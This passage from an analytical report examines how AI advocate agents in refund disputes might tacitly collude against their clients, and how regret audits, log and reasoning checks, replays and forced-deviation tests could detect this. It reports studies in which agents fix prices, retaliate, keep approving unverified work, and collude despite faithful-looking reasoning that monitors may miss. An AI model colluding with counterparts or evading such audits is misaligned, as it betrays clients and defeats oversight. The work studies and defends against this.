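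Competition also leaves debaters some control over what the judge learns. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater often has several truthful arguments that would win, and can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. In their mathematical model, this choice lets a debater give the judge extra information without reducing its chance of winning, and the amount of extra information can grow with each round. They propose having the opponent check for a slant that persists over several rounds.

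A repeat player could use the same freedom to leave information out. The shoppers' advocate might win the jacket case with the photographs alone and never mention that the same warehouse had damaged forty other parcels. The shopper would get her full 80 dollars, and the arbitrator's decision would be correct. But a finding about the warehouse could help forty other shoppers, and if the advocate's reward depended only on the jacket case, it would lose nothing by sparing the merchants' advocate that finding.

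## Detecting collusion between advocates

An arbitrator who hears a single dispute over a torn jacket cannot tell what the two advocates left out. Anyone who suspects the advocates of colluding needs information from outside the case. The easiest way to get it is to read the terms of a settlement. The most intrusive way is to copy both agents, make one copy press its case hard, and watch how the other responds. Every method can raise a false alarm, because weak evidence, shared habits and honest compromise can produce the same results as collusion.

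### Warning signs in a settlement's terms

American judges already look for collusion in class actions, where a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Most class members never speak to the lawyers, so Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge to approve any settlement. The judge must consider whether the two sides bargained at arm's length, whether the class gets enough given the risks of a trial, and what the lawyers receive.

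Direct proof of collusion is rare, so courts look for signs of it in the settlement terms. A well-known list of these signs comes from *In re Bluetooth Headset Products Liability Litigation*, a 2011 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Buyers of wireless headsets had complained that the makers did not warn them about hearing loss. The settlement gave the buyers no money, charities $100,000, and the buyers' lawyers up to $800,000.

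That imbalance between the lawyers' fee and the class's recovery was one of the court's warning signs. Another was a "clear sailing" clause, in which the defendant promises not to contest the lawyers' fee up to an agreed amount. Defendants mostly care about the total they pay, so one that agrees not to contest the fee may have received something in return, such as a cheaper deal with the class. The court also objected that any part of the fee the judge refused to award would go back to the defendant, so a class member who persuaded the judge to cut the fee would win nothing for the class. Settlements that return unclaimed money to the defendant raise a similar concern, since a $10 million fund may cost the defendant only $1 million if few people file claims.

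Each of these terms can have an innocent explanation. A class with a weak case may deserve very little, even if its lawyers worked on it for years. A defendant may want a clear sailing clause so that it knows its total cost. The Ninth Circuit sent the headset settlement back because the trial judge had not examined the warning signs closely enough, but it did not find that the lawyers had colluded.

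A reviewer could read an AI advocate's contracts in the same way. It would be a warning sign if the merchants' side paid the shoppers' agent a fee for each closed case, or if refunds that shoppers failed to collect within 30 days went back to the merchants. But this method only works when the benefit to the advocates appears in writing, so it would miss two agents that argue less forcefully against each other to save computing costs.

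### Screens for unusual results

Competition authorities search bidding records for patterns that independent bidders would be unlikely to produce, such as bids that barely vary although costs do, bids that rise and fall together, and firms that take turns winning. They need little more than prices, dates and the bidders' names. At the refund desk, a similar pattern would be settlements that cluster at 40 dollars regardless of the evidence. That clustering might have an innocent explanation, such as a platform that suggests half the price by default.

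A screen that examines one party at a time can miss collusion entirely. Xu, Wu and colleagues prove this for auctions in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026). Suppose two bidders each bid a uniformly random amount between 0 and 1, and the seller receives the higher bid. The seller gets 2/3 on average if they bid independently, but only 1/2 if they collude by always submitting identical bids. Each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases, so a test of one bidder's record flags colluding bidders no more often than honest ones, however much data it has.

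Advocates that collude by taking turns winning could escape a screen based only on outcomes. Suppose the shopper gets $70 in half of honest disputes over $100 and $30 in the other half, depending on the evidence. If the advocates took turns instead, each would have the same mix of results, but the evidence would no longer decide who won. A useful screen therefore has to include some measure of the evidence.

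Comparing two parties' results avoids the blind spot but raises more false alarms. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders in the auctions that decide who assembles blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Many bidders still moved together after the researchers accounted for public information. To keep false alarms at 5%, a screen would have to ignore any correlation below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how the researchers cleaned the data. More data would not lower this threshold, because the similarities between the bidders were real.

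Two advocates may settle cases alike without reacting to each other, for example because they are built on the same model. Xu and colleagues had 20 language models bid in auctions, each under three different prompts. After accounting for the auction's details, the bids of agents running the same model were slightly correlated (0.053), while those of agents running different models were almost uncorrelated.

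In the Ethereum auctions, several bidders were also one operator using different names, which can be lawful. Xu and colleagues think regulators should count independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. When they traced 40 bidding names to 23 operators, a standard measure of market concentration more than tripled. A dispute platform could at least record the company and model behind each advocate.

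### Familiar and unfamiliar opponents

Tacit collusion depends on advocates meeting the same opponents again, so the most informative test compares an advocate's results against familiar opponents with its results against strangers. Johnston and Waldfogel compared lawyers this way, but they had no settlement amounts or measure of each claim's strength. A platform would have the amounts, and a reviewer who sees neither the result nor the advocates' names could judge each claim's strength by grading the evidence.

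The table gives invented averages for refund disputes over an 80-dollar item, half with strong claims and half with weak ones.

| Average refund | Strong claims | Weak claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Against strangers** | $70 | $10 | $40 |
| **Against familiar opponents** | $45 | $35 | $40 |

The overall average is the same, so a test that looked only at averages would find nothing. But strong evidence adds $60 to the refund against a stranger and only $10 against a familiar opponent. Shoppers with good photographs lose $25 each, and so do merchants who face weak claims. An analyst can estimate this with the equation

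refund = a + b × strong + c × familiar + d × (strong × familiar),

where "strong" and "familiar" are each 1 or 0. In the table, a is 10, b is 60, c is 25 and d is −50. A negative d means that evidence counts for less between advocates that know each other. The full analysis would also account for how each advocate performs in general.

Advocates may also do worse against familiar opponents because the platform assigns those pairs harder cases. Assigning opponents at random would rule this out. Experience can also change results without collusion. For example, two advocates who have learned that many photographs in their market are fake would rightly give photographs less weight.

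AI advocates handle enough cases to make this test practical. If refunds for similar claims typically vary by about $20 around their average, detecting a $5 difference between two groups' averages takes about 340 cases in each group (for a 90% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate). A desk that settles 300 disputes a day could collect these in a few days, while a human lawyer might need decades.

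The test can also miss a truce that agents keep out of habit. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's programming work. A rule allowed an agent to approve the work only after seeing its partner's complete log, but the message limit was too low to send one. Approving anyway usually earned a reward, and the agents learned to do it. Cahyono then stopped the reward and replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy that had no memory.

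The fresh agents never approved unverified work, but their experienced partners often still did. GPT-6-Luna's approval rate fell from 88% with its old partner to 73% with a stranger, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 100% to 99%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's from 100% to 56%. Comparing behavior with familiar and unfamiliar partners would therefore have revealed almost nothing wrong with DeepSeek. These agents worked on the same side and the work they approved was usually sound, so the experiment doesn't show advocates betraying their clients. Still, it suggests that an advocate that performs equally badly against every opponent could have learned to do so during a truce with one of them.

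Investigators can also look at what an advocate does after its opponent has pressed hard. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, measure retaliation by comparing how often an agent chooses each action after its opponent cooperates and after it defects:

distance = ½ Σ |P(action after defection) − P(action after cooperation)|.

If the merchants' advocate contests 20% of claims after a quiet case and 70% after a hard-fought one, the distance is 0.5. If it ignores past cases, the distance is 0. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that when threats sustain cooperation between two players, the distance must exceed a minimum that depends on the payoffs and the discount factor. In their setting, mislabelling moves lowers the guaranteed distance by up to twice the error rate. If the minimum were 0.3 and one label in ten were wrong, the guaranteed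 distance could fall to 0.1. This is a serious problem for disputes, where it is difficult to define what counts as pressing hard.

A high score can also have an innocent cause. For example, a bad batch of jackets would lead to many strong claims in the same week, and an honest merchants' advocate might examine all of them more closely.

### How much a flag is worth

Suppose a platform screens 10,000 pairs of advocates, and 1% of them collude. The screen catches 90% of colluding pairs but also flags 5% of honest ones. It flags 90 of the 100 colluding pairs and 495 of the 9,900 honest pairs. Only 90 of the 585 flagged pairs, about 15%, are colluding:

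(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

If 10% of pairs colluded, about 67% of the flagged pairs would be colluding. Nobody knows the true rate for AI advocates, so a platform cannot yet say how likely a flagged pair is to be colluding.

A flag is a reason to check the pair again, preferably with a different kind of test. Suppose the platform gives the 585 flagged pairs a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. The second test flags 81 colluding pairs and about 25 honest ones, so about three quarters of the pairs flagged twice are colluding. The other 19 of the original 100 colluding pairs pass one of the tests and are missed.

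But if the same innocent cause, such as a shared model, can trigger both tests, the second adds very little. In the worst case, all 495 honest pairs fail again and only 14% of the pairs still flagged are colluding. After screening pairs by their results, the platform should therefore check them against a different kind of evidence.

### Regret audits

A regret audit examines whether an agent could have done better with the choices it had. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, designed one for sellers. The auditor calculates swap regret (which they call calibrated regret), the most the seller could have gained by consistently replacing each price it used with another:

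regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)].

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another. The seller's profit uₜ(p) is (p − c) × xₜ(p), where c is its cost and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold at price p, given its rivals' actual prices that round.

In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller can recognise customers who will not pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all customers would have earned the seller more, so it passes the weaker test of regret. It fails the stricter test because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 every time it charged 0.66.

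The auditor needs to know what would have happened at prices the seller did not charge, but it doesn't need the seller's program or its rivals' records. In the 2024 version, the seller supplies this information by trying every price at least occasionally and recording the odds of choosing each one. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement and, for prices the seller never tried, assume the worst result consistent with the data.

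The guarantee for the original version can require a great deal of data. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the number of rounds that is enough grows with

(k × p̄ / (α × r̄))² × log(k / δ),

where k is the number of prices, p̄ the highest price, α the smallest chance of trying any price, r̄ the regret the auditor will tolerate, and δ the chance that the test is wrong. With five prices, each tried at least 5% of the time, and a tolerance of 10% of the highest price, the squared part alone is a million. At 300 disputes a day, a million rounds take about nine years. This is a worst-case figure that leaves out a constant, and a practical audit might need far fewer.

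Passing shows that, for some plausible cost, the seller responded nearly as well as it could to its rivals in each round. A seller can therefore pass by behaving as though its costs were higher than they are. In the 2025 paper, learning algorithms that had reached high prices failed when the auditor considered a narrow range of costs, but passed when the range extended far above their true cost. Failing doesn't prove collusion, since a seller that prices badly also has regret. Xu and colleagues add that honest bidders will also appear to have regret if they vary their bids for reasons an auditor cannot see. A threshold loose enough to pass them may also pass colluders.

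An auditor measuring an advocate's regret must also decide whether to use the advocate's payoff or its client's. In the earlier example with a 10% fee, an advocate in a truce could have pressed alone and raised its own earnings from $4.50 to $5.50 and its client's result from $45 to $70. The advocate's regret is $1 and its client's is $25. With a 5% fee, the client's regret is still $25, but the advocate's is zero because pressing would have cost it more than the extra fee. Calculating both helps to separate a truce, in which an advocate gives up immediate earnings, from ordinary neglect. But an incompetent advocate could also show regret on both measures.

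The audit can detect advocates that take turns losing, which average results don't reveal. An advocate with a 30% fee earns $9.00 when it goes easy on its turn to lose, but would have earned $13.50 by pressing its case. Its regret averages $2.25 per dispute, even though its client's results average $50.

Differences between disputes are harder to handle. Hartline and colleagues assume that a seller's cost stays fixed while demand changes, but every client has different evidence and a different alternative to settling. Suppose half the claims are strong, and the merchants' advocate would pay up to $70 on those and up to $40 on the weak ones. The shoppers' advocate always asks for $40 and gets it. Asking for $70 every time would have averaged only $35, because the weak claims would have brought in nothing. No other single demand does better than $40, so the advocate has no regret and passes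 the test. But it could have averaged $55 by using the photographs to identify the strong claims and asking for $70 on those.

Hartline and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that a seller can also pass the audit by ignoring information it has. For disputes, the solution would be to grade the evidence and audit each grade separately. The advocate would then have a regret of $30 on strong claims. Each grade would need its own data, so this could work for thousands of similar refunds but not for a few dozen injury claims. Hartline and colleagues also describe a test for procurement auctions that allows costs to vary, but it requires every bidder's history and assumptions about what the bidders believed.

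### Checking what the advocates wrote

Negotiation logs can show how a client got a poor result. Liu's test of negotiating agents found frequent breaches of duty, and it detects most breaches with fixed rules instead of another model's opinion. Each private fact contains a distinctive string, such as an account balance or a licence number, and the agent has disclosed the fact if that string appears in a message to the opponent. A settlement in the range that requires the client's consent is a breach if the log contains no earlier approval. Liu also counts cases in which the agent never shared useful evidence that it was allowed to share.

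Even fixed rules can flag innocent behaviour. Liu's original rule counted an agent as revealing its client's limit when it had only repeated an offer that happened to equal the limit. Another rule counted an agent as obeying an instruction planted by the opponent when its client had approved the acceptance. Some models' rates of faithful success were up to 5.9 percentage points lower under the original definitions than under the revised ones.

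These checks are better at finding broken rules than weak effort. In Liu's test, a settlement of 40 dollars does not breach any duty if the shopper would have accepted 20 and her agent had permission to settle. Unused evidence is a better sign of weak effort, especially if an advocate leaves it out more often against familiar opponents. To find unused evidence, the reviewer needs the client's private file as well as the messages, and so learns everything the advocate was supposed to keep confidential.

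Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act. A written plan to go easy on an opponent in exchange for later favours would be strong evidence of collusion, but the absence of one proves little. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared what nine models wrote while setting prices with the factors that statistically predicted their prices. With two sellers, GPT-5's explanations matched its behaviour best, scoring 0.94 out of 1, yet it captured 56% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, so an auditor who investigated only misleading explanations would have missed it.

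Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 98% of the extra profit. It described the causes of its pricing less accurately, but its stated intentions matched its prices more closely than any other model's. It also wrote openly about cooperating, so a regulator could have detected this by reading what it wrote. The results support Lee and Park's conclusion that reading is not enough on its own, but not the stronger claim in their subtitle that reading "cannot detect" collusion. They identified intentions from lists of words and did not test whether the sellers would punish a price cut.

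Agents' reasoning can also suggest collusion when they are not colluding. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five sellers trade with five buyers and asked another model to score the sellers' reasoning for signs of coordination. When sellers could not message each other, their reasoning still showed some cooperative tendencies, but after the first ten rounds they did not ask for more than the competitive price. Tran and Yu's agents likewise often wrote about price wars without waging them.

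In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared messages directly with actions. They gave two agents in a cooperative team a private channel and measured whether the two began making choices that favoured themselves over the rest of the team. When nobody told the pair to collude, their choices shifted this way with 11 of 19 models, but another model that read the messages reported a clear increase in collusion for only two. The 11 are weak evidence of hidden collusion, because about half of the models would show some increase by chance if the channel had no effect. They also found "collusion on paper", where agents planned to collude but often chose harmless actions. Their method requires the auditor to know which agents might be colluding, which is less of a problem in a dispute, where the suspects are the two opposing advocates.

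### Replaying a case with a fresh advocate

An independent replay gives the same case file to an advocate that has never met the opponent. If the original advocate got a shopper 40 dollars for a torn jacket and fresh advocates usually get 65, the difference is a rough measure of what she lost. A fresh copy of the merchants' advocate could act as the opponent, since the original's recorded messages cannot answer new arguments. The reviewer should run each case many times because the agents' answers will vary.

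Cahyono's experiment supports removing all of the shared history. When both agents lost their entire memory and the reward had stopped, approvals of unverified work ended in all 45 saved histories. Cahyono also tested deleting only one kind of record (past messages, private notes or the reasons for earlier verdicts) in each of three models. The approvals continued in eight of the nine combinations. A new advocate that still receives a summary of how the two sides usually settle may therefore repeat the old result.

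A full reset has the opposite disadvantage of removing honest knowledge. The original advocate may have accepted 40 dollars because it knew from experience that this warehouse's packing videos were reliable. The reviewer could put such facts back into the case file, but would first have to separate them from memories that were part of the truce.

The replay can also miss habits that came from training. If self-play taught the model to offer half, every fresh copy will do the same. Using a different model avoids this, but the new one may get more money just because it bargains better. Running both would help locate the problem. If a fresh copy of the original model gets 65 dollars, the problem lies in the shared history. If it gets 40 dollars and a different model gets 65, the problem lies in the original model's training or ability.

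### Making one advocate press harder

None of these tests shows directly whether an advocate would be punished for ending the truce. Tran and Yu's forced-deviation test checks for such punishment in pricing, where it distinguished agents with almost identical prices and profits. To adapt it, a tester would make two copies of the refund desk, including both advocates' memories and the queue of coming disputes. The tester would leave one copy unchanged and, in the other, force the shoppers' advocate to press hard in the jacket case by submitting every photograph, refusing the first two offers and filing a chargeback.

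The tester then looks only at the disputes after the jacket case, which involve other shoppers, items and evidence. A merchants' advocate that fights back over the jacket may only be doing its job. If it also contests the next shopper's clear claim for a broken lamp, it is penalizing her for what happened in someone else's case.

Even then, the advocate might have an honest reason for changing its behavior. After one hard-fought dispute, a merchants' advocate could reasonably expect the next to be hard too and prepare more thoroughly. The tester therefore needs a placebo like Tran and Yu's, in this case an advocate with the same memory that is told to consider only the current client. Comparing two copies with no forced change would show how much the results vary by chance.

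In the example with a 10% fee, an advocate that presses alone earns $1 more in that dispute. If its opponent responds by pressing in the next three disputes, the advocate earns at least $1 less in each and ends up at least $2 worse off, so the response counts as enforcement. If the placebo responds by pressing in only half a dispute more on average, the advocate still gains 50 cents by pressing. The tester should count the advocates' losses, not the clients', because the retaliation in this example helps the clients, who do better when both advocates press than when neither does.

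As in pricing, forcing an advocate to deviate only once would miss an opponent that tolerates one hard-fought case but retaliates after five. A tester could make the advocate press hard in several cases in a row, but would have to simulate many more disputes. The simulated copies of the advocates must also include whatever carries information between cases. If the merchants' advocate changes only when its operator retrains it each month, a simulation of a single day will show no retaliation.

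For agents that cannot be copied, Tran and Yu suggest building a replica of the market or forcing deviations in some real markets and comparing those markets with similar ones. Forcing deviations is easier to justify for advocates than for sellers, because clients hire advocates to press strong claims. An operator could pick strong claims at random, press them fully, and watch what happens to other clients' cases in the following days. Any retaliation would harm those other clients, who had not agreed to the test.

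### Who could run the tests

The shopper with the torn jacket sees only one offer and one result, so she can't tell whether the advocates colluded or she was unlucky. Which parties have enough information to detect collusion depends on the test used.

| Test | Who could run it |
|---|---|
| Settlement terms | A judge, or anyone who can see the terms and the advocates' fees |
| Screens and comparisons of opponents | The platform, an operator with many cases, or a group that pools clients' results |
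| Regret audit | The operator, or a regulator with access to its records |
| Log checks | The operator, an outside auditor, or a client who can obtain the log of her own case |
| Independent replay | The operator, an outside auditor, or a client with her complete case file |
| Forced deviation | The platform if it runs both agents, or the two operators together |

An operator has the best access to its own agent, but it may profit from a truce that saves computing and staff time. A platform sees both sides' results, though it may earn more when disputes close quickly. Outside auditors have less reason to overlook a truce, but they depend on records that the operators choose or are required to keep.

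A consumer organisation could detect smaller differences than a single shopper could. If it collected about 700 settled refund disputes, half against familiar opponents and half against unfamiliar ones, it could detect a $5 difference in the average refund. It would need to know which agents had handled each case and how often they had met. Disappointed clients would be more likely to report their results, which would make refunds look smaller than they are. The comparison would still be fair unless disappointed clients were especially likely to report after their agent had met a familiar opponent.

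## Preventing collusion through pay, model choice, memory and legal duty

A truce between two advocates can continue after it is detected, but only if both gain from it, expect to meet again, can tell how the other behaved last time, and respond when the other starts to press harder. An operator, a platform or a court can weaken any of these conditions. But honest advocates also rely on most of them when they exchange documents early and settle clear claims quickly. Many of the remedies therefore make things somewhat worse for clients whose advocates already serve them well.

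### Pay that follows the client's result

Paying advocates a larger share of the client's result makes collusion harder to sustain, as the earlier fee example showed. But two advocates can still gain by taking turns losing, because each bears the whole $1.50 cost of pressing and collects only part of the benefit.

An operator could split the cost in the same proportion as the result, so that an advocate with a 30% share would pay 45 cents and its client would pay the rest. Each advocate would earn $14.55 when both press and $13.50 when neither does, so they would no longer gain by both going easy. They would still earn slightly more by taking turns, about $14.78 on average. But an advocate would have to give up $5.55 on its losing turn to gain $6.00 on the next, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.925 instead of 0.75. Agents that meet hundreds of times a day could reach even that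 threshold, so this kind of pay makes collusion harder without ruling it out.

It does little harm to honest cooperation, because two advocates that avoid a pointless fight save money for their clients and themselves. But the client has to trust the operator's account of its costs, which an operator could inflate as a lawyer can pad hours. A reward equal to one client's result minus the other's would remove every gain from collusion, but also the gain from honest cooperation. If two advocates saved each client $5, the difference between the clients' results would stay the same and the advocates would earn nothing for the saving.

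Correcting agents' pay may also fail to stop collusion that has already begun. Most of Cahyono's agents kept approving each other's unverified work after a notice that the reward had stopped, and an unexplained fine for each approval had no clear effect. The agents stopped as soon as they could send each other complete logs, because they then read the logs and rejected faulty work. This evidence comes from one programming game, but it suggests that an operator that corrects an advocate's pay should also clear the advocate's records or retrain it.

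### Warnings, damages and sanctions

Most experiments on preventing collusion concern prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, rebuilt Fish and colleagues' two-seller market with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried three remedies. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, sellers given the more collusive of the two original prompts reached 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered this to 0.24, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs.

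Garra's second remedy subtracted expected damages from each seller's profit:

profit the seller sees = actual profit − φ × X.

Here φ is the chance of detection, which rises with the market price, and X is the seller's accumulated overcharge. The index fell to 0.08, although nobody had told the agents about the penalty and the penalty took less than 5% of their profit by the end. The design follows a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not.

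The third remedy added a seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. This pushed the other two sellers' prices below the competitive price for the enlarged market, which Garra thinks may be too much pressure. The experiment used one model and seven runs per condition, so it gives only a rough ranking of the remedies. Adding a seller also has no equivalent in a dispute between two parties.

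Damages are easier to adapt. A platform could charge an advocate in proportion to the gap between its client's result and what fresh advocates obtain on the same evidence. But Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly, whereas the value of a disputed claim is always an estimate. An honest advocate would sometimes pay damages for accepting a sensible compromise, and might start refusing them.

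*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule that agents only read with rules that a program enforced. Pairs of agents chose how much of several goods to produce, and could collude by dividing the goods between them. The program checked market results against published rules and imposed sanctions. With enforcement, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs in each condition. The written prohibition alone brought no reliable improvement.

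### Training agents not to retaliate

Sivachandran and Paleja try to stop agents from enforcing collusion. In training, they subtract a multiple of their measure of retaliation from the agent's reward. This lowers the reward for an agent that punishes its opponent, but not for one that ignores the opponent's past moves.

The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly. Two sellers that have stopped threatening each other may both keep charging the monopoly price because neither has learned that undercutting is now safe. Sivachandran and Paleja therefore added invented experiences in which the agents cut their price and nobody retaliated. These experiences alone had almost no effect, but combined with a strong enough penalty they lowered the collusion index for two Q-learning sellers from 0.88 to nearly 0. Three sellers required a larger penalty. The mathematical guarantee applies only to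 two players whose collusion depends on punishment, and the experiments used learning programs much simpler than language models.

Some retaliation protects clients. A merchants' advocate that has caught the shoppers' advocate using a fake photograph should examine the next photograph more closely. The method can allow for this because the designer chooses which moves count as defection. The designer could penalise an advocate for retaliating against strong evidence but not for responding to fabricated evidence. Sivachandran and Paleja see this choice as an advantage, but it requires a way to tell hard advocacy from dishonest advocacy, and in many disputes the two sides are arguing about that distinction.

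### Why mixing models may fail

If two copies of one model cooperate easily, requiring different models is the obvious remedy. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which differences between sellers affect collusion. They used the same kind of market as Calvano and colleagues, with 10 runs of up to 1,000 periods for each combination. Unless the table indicates otherwise, the sellers ran a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and their prompts told them how much to value future profit.

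| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% | 195 |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% | 151 |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% | did not settle |
| Three patient | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | 11% | 542 |
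| Five patient | 3% | did not settle |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 458 |

A short-sighted seller has no reason to keep future prices high, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot respond when the rival cuts them. The Q-learner's prices were too erratic for the language model to establish a stable pattern.

The lowest of the five sellers' final prices averaged 1.51, about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers, which is about 1.31 under the same demand formula. Keppo and colleagues measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. This makes the five-seller result look more reassuring than it is, because more competitors should lower prices.

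Giving one seller a smaller model hardly lowered the price, though the sellers took more than twice as long to settle. In a typical run, the larger model chose a high price early and seldom changed it, while the smaller one experimented and gradually learned to follow. The larger model then charged 1.75 and the smaller one 1.80. The difference in size gave neither seller a reason to compete. Mixing models may therefore fail to prevent collusion whenever the agents still have the same goal, see the same information and can follow each other's moves. In Lee's experiments, mixing models from four companies did not reliably lower prices either.

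Even the differences that helped had less effect with another model. In five runs per condition with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 57% above the competitive level. Making one seller short-sighted reduced this to 36%, and hiding prices from one reduced it to 42%. An instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices much further, to 29% below the competitive level, which was close to cost. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found a written prohibition unreliable, so the effect of an instruction probably depends heavily on the model and the setting. An advocate told not to collude might ignore the instruction or refuse even to exchange documents. In Liu's negotiations, neither instructions nor a guard written in code made the one model tested much more faithful to its client.

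Evidence is also mixed on whether making agents less patient prevents collusion. The sellers in Keppo's experiments priced competitively when their prompts made them short-sighted, but Fish and colleagues' GPT-5.2 agents hardly reacted when told to prefer early profit.

No one yet knows whether two different models acting as advocates would press their clients' claims harder than two copies of one model. Different models are less likely to share a habit such as offering half. But developers train most models to help whoever they are talking to, so two models from different companies could still both be soft on each other.

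The remedies that worked best on prices would also be unfair in a dispute. In one of Keppo's runs, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60 while the better-informed seller undercut it at 1.55, which benefited customers. In a dispute, the same kind of mismatch would harm a client whose advocate lacked the other side's record or had a deliberately weaker model.

### Hiding identities, clearing memory and rotating advocates

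An advocate cannot reward or punish a particular opponent if it does not know who the opponent is. A platform could therefore remove names from its messages and match advocates at random. This works only if each side has many advocates. If merchants have only one advocate at the refund desk, its opponents will know who it is even without a name. An agent's wording or pattern of offers might also reveal its identity.

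The platform would also have to hide which model each advocate runs on. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes agents that usually defect in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers could induce them to cooperate by giving them, before play, a score for how similarly the two players behaved on a set of test questions. If two agents decide alike, one that cooperates can expect the other to do the same. This cooperation needs neither memory nor punishment, so two advocates that learned they were copies of the same model might argue less forcefully against each other even in their first dispute.

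Clearing memory between cases removes the record that a truce depends on. The clearing has to be thorough, because Cahyono's agents often kept their habit when they lost only part of their records. But in a small trial with one model, the habit lasted only as long as the agents remembered rounds in which it had earned a reward, so limiting agents to a short memory might be enough. Clearing memory doesn't help if the advocate learned to go easy in training.

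Rotating agents does not reliably prevent collusion while colluding still earns them more. When Cahyono replaced one of two agents and kept the reward the same, the pair returned to approving unverified work within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, even though the newcomer ran on a different model. An advocate brought in from outside might likewise learn to collude from its first few opponents.

All these measures also destroy reputations, which Gilson and Mnookin argued let honest lawyers trust each other. In their example of a $100 dispute, honest disclosure was worth $15 to each client. In the example of advocates going easy, a truce cost each client $5. If anonymity ended both kinds of cooperation, clients would gain overall only if truces were more than three times as common as honest disclosure. The real amounts will differ, but a platform that hides identities without estimating those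 amounts could easily leave its users worse off.

A platform might still let agents build a reputation for honesty. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, point out that reputations work only if agents have lasting identities, because an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. The platform could hold those identities itself and show each advocate how often its opponent's documents had proved false, but not who the opponent was or how hard it had fought.

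Reid and colleagues also describe cryptographic methods that certify a single claim, such as that someone has enough money, without revealing the account balance. A similar certificate could confirm that a photograph was genuine, so that an advocate could trust the evidence without knowing who sent it. Certificates would not fully replace reputation, because they can't show that an advocate has handed over all of its damaging evidence. A good reputation can also mislead, since an agent may behave well for a long time and then cheat when the stakes are highest.

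Reid and colleagues note that a company whose agent colludes on prices usually profits, so they want the marketplace's rules to require such controls. In an adversarial forum, by contrast, a merchant whose advocate colludes loses money and has a strong reason to want them. The company that runs the advocate may not, so the law's treatment of that company matters.

### The duty of loyalty

American agency law already forbids human agents from trading away a principal's interests for their own gain. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) illustrates this duty of loyalty with an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference. This breaches the duty even though the principal got the widgets at the agreed price, because everything the agent does within the relationship must benefit the principal.

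The duty suits the refund case well because a shopper would only have to prove that her advocate gave up part of a strong claim for its own advantage, not that the two advocates had an agreement. The duty also permits honest cooperation, such as an advocate settling early because that is best for its client.

Applying it to software is harder. Unlike a human agent, software doesn't consent to the relationship and can't face financial or criminal penalties for abusing it, so any penalty has to fall on a person or company. Riedl and Desai are especially concerned about the company that supplies the agent. In their example, a user wants an item for under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and at $450. The agent pays $450 because its company has a deal with that seller, and the user never learns of the cheaper offer. A truce that saves the operator computing costs creates the same conflict,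 except that the operator benefits from avoided work instead of a payment.

Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to be loyal as well, because training now aims mostly at helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Li and Shi make the related criticism that developers largely design and test agents without considering a principal whom the agent must defend from the person it is talking to. Training for loyalty need not make a model worse at other things. One of the small models that Huang and colleagues trained to protect private information showed no loss on four tests of mathematics and narrative reasoning, though they trained it only once.

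A legal duty on the operator would be hard for the shopper to enforce. She would have to prove that the company owed her loyalty, which its terms of service might deny. She would also need evidence that her agent had held back, and she is unlikely to pay an expert to find it with only 80 dollars at stake. A regulator or consumer group that can examine thousands of cases could enforce the duty more effectively.

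### One company's model on both sides

Lawyers' ethics rules restrict one lawyer or firm from acting for both sides of a dispute. Hylton (2021), in *Selling Out*, justifies such rules by the lawyer's temptation to sell out the client. A lawyer can sell the client's secrets to the opponent, or take the opponent's money to give the client bad advice about their rights. The opponent often knows what this is worth and will bid for it, while the client seldom realises that anything is for sale. Hylton concludes that whenever a vulnerable client places any value on a right, the lawyer earns more by selling the client out than by arranging consent to the conflict on terms that benefit everyone.

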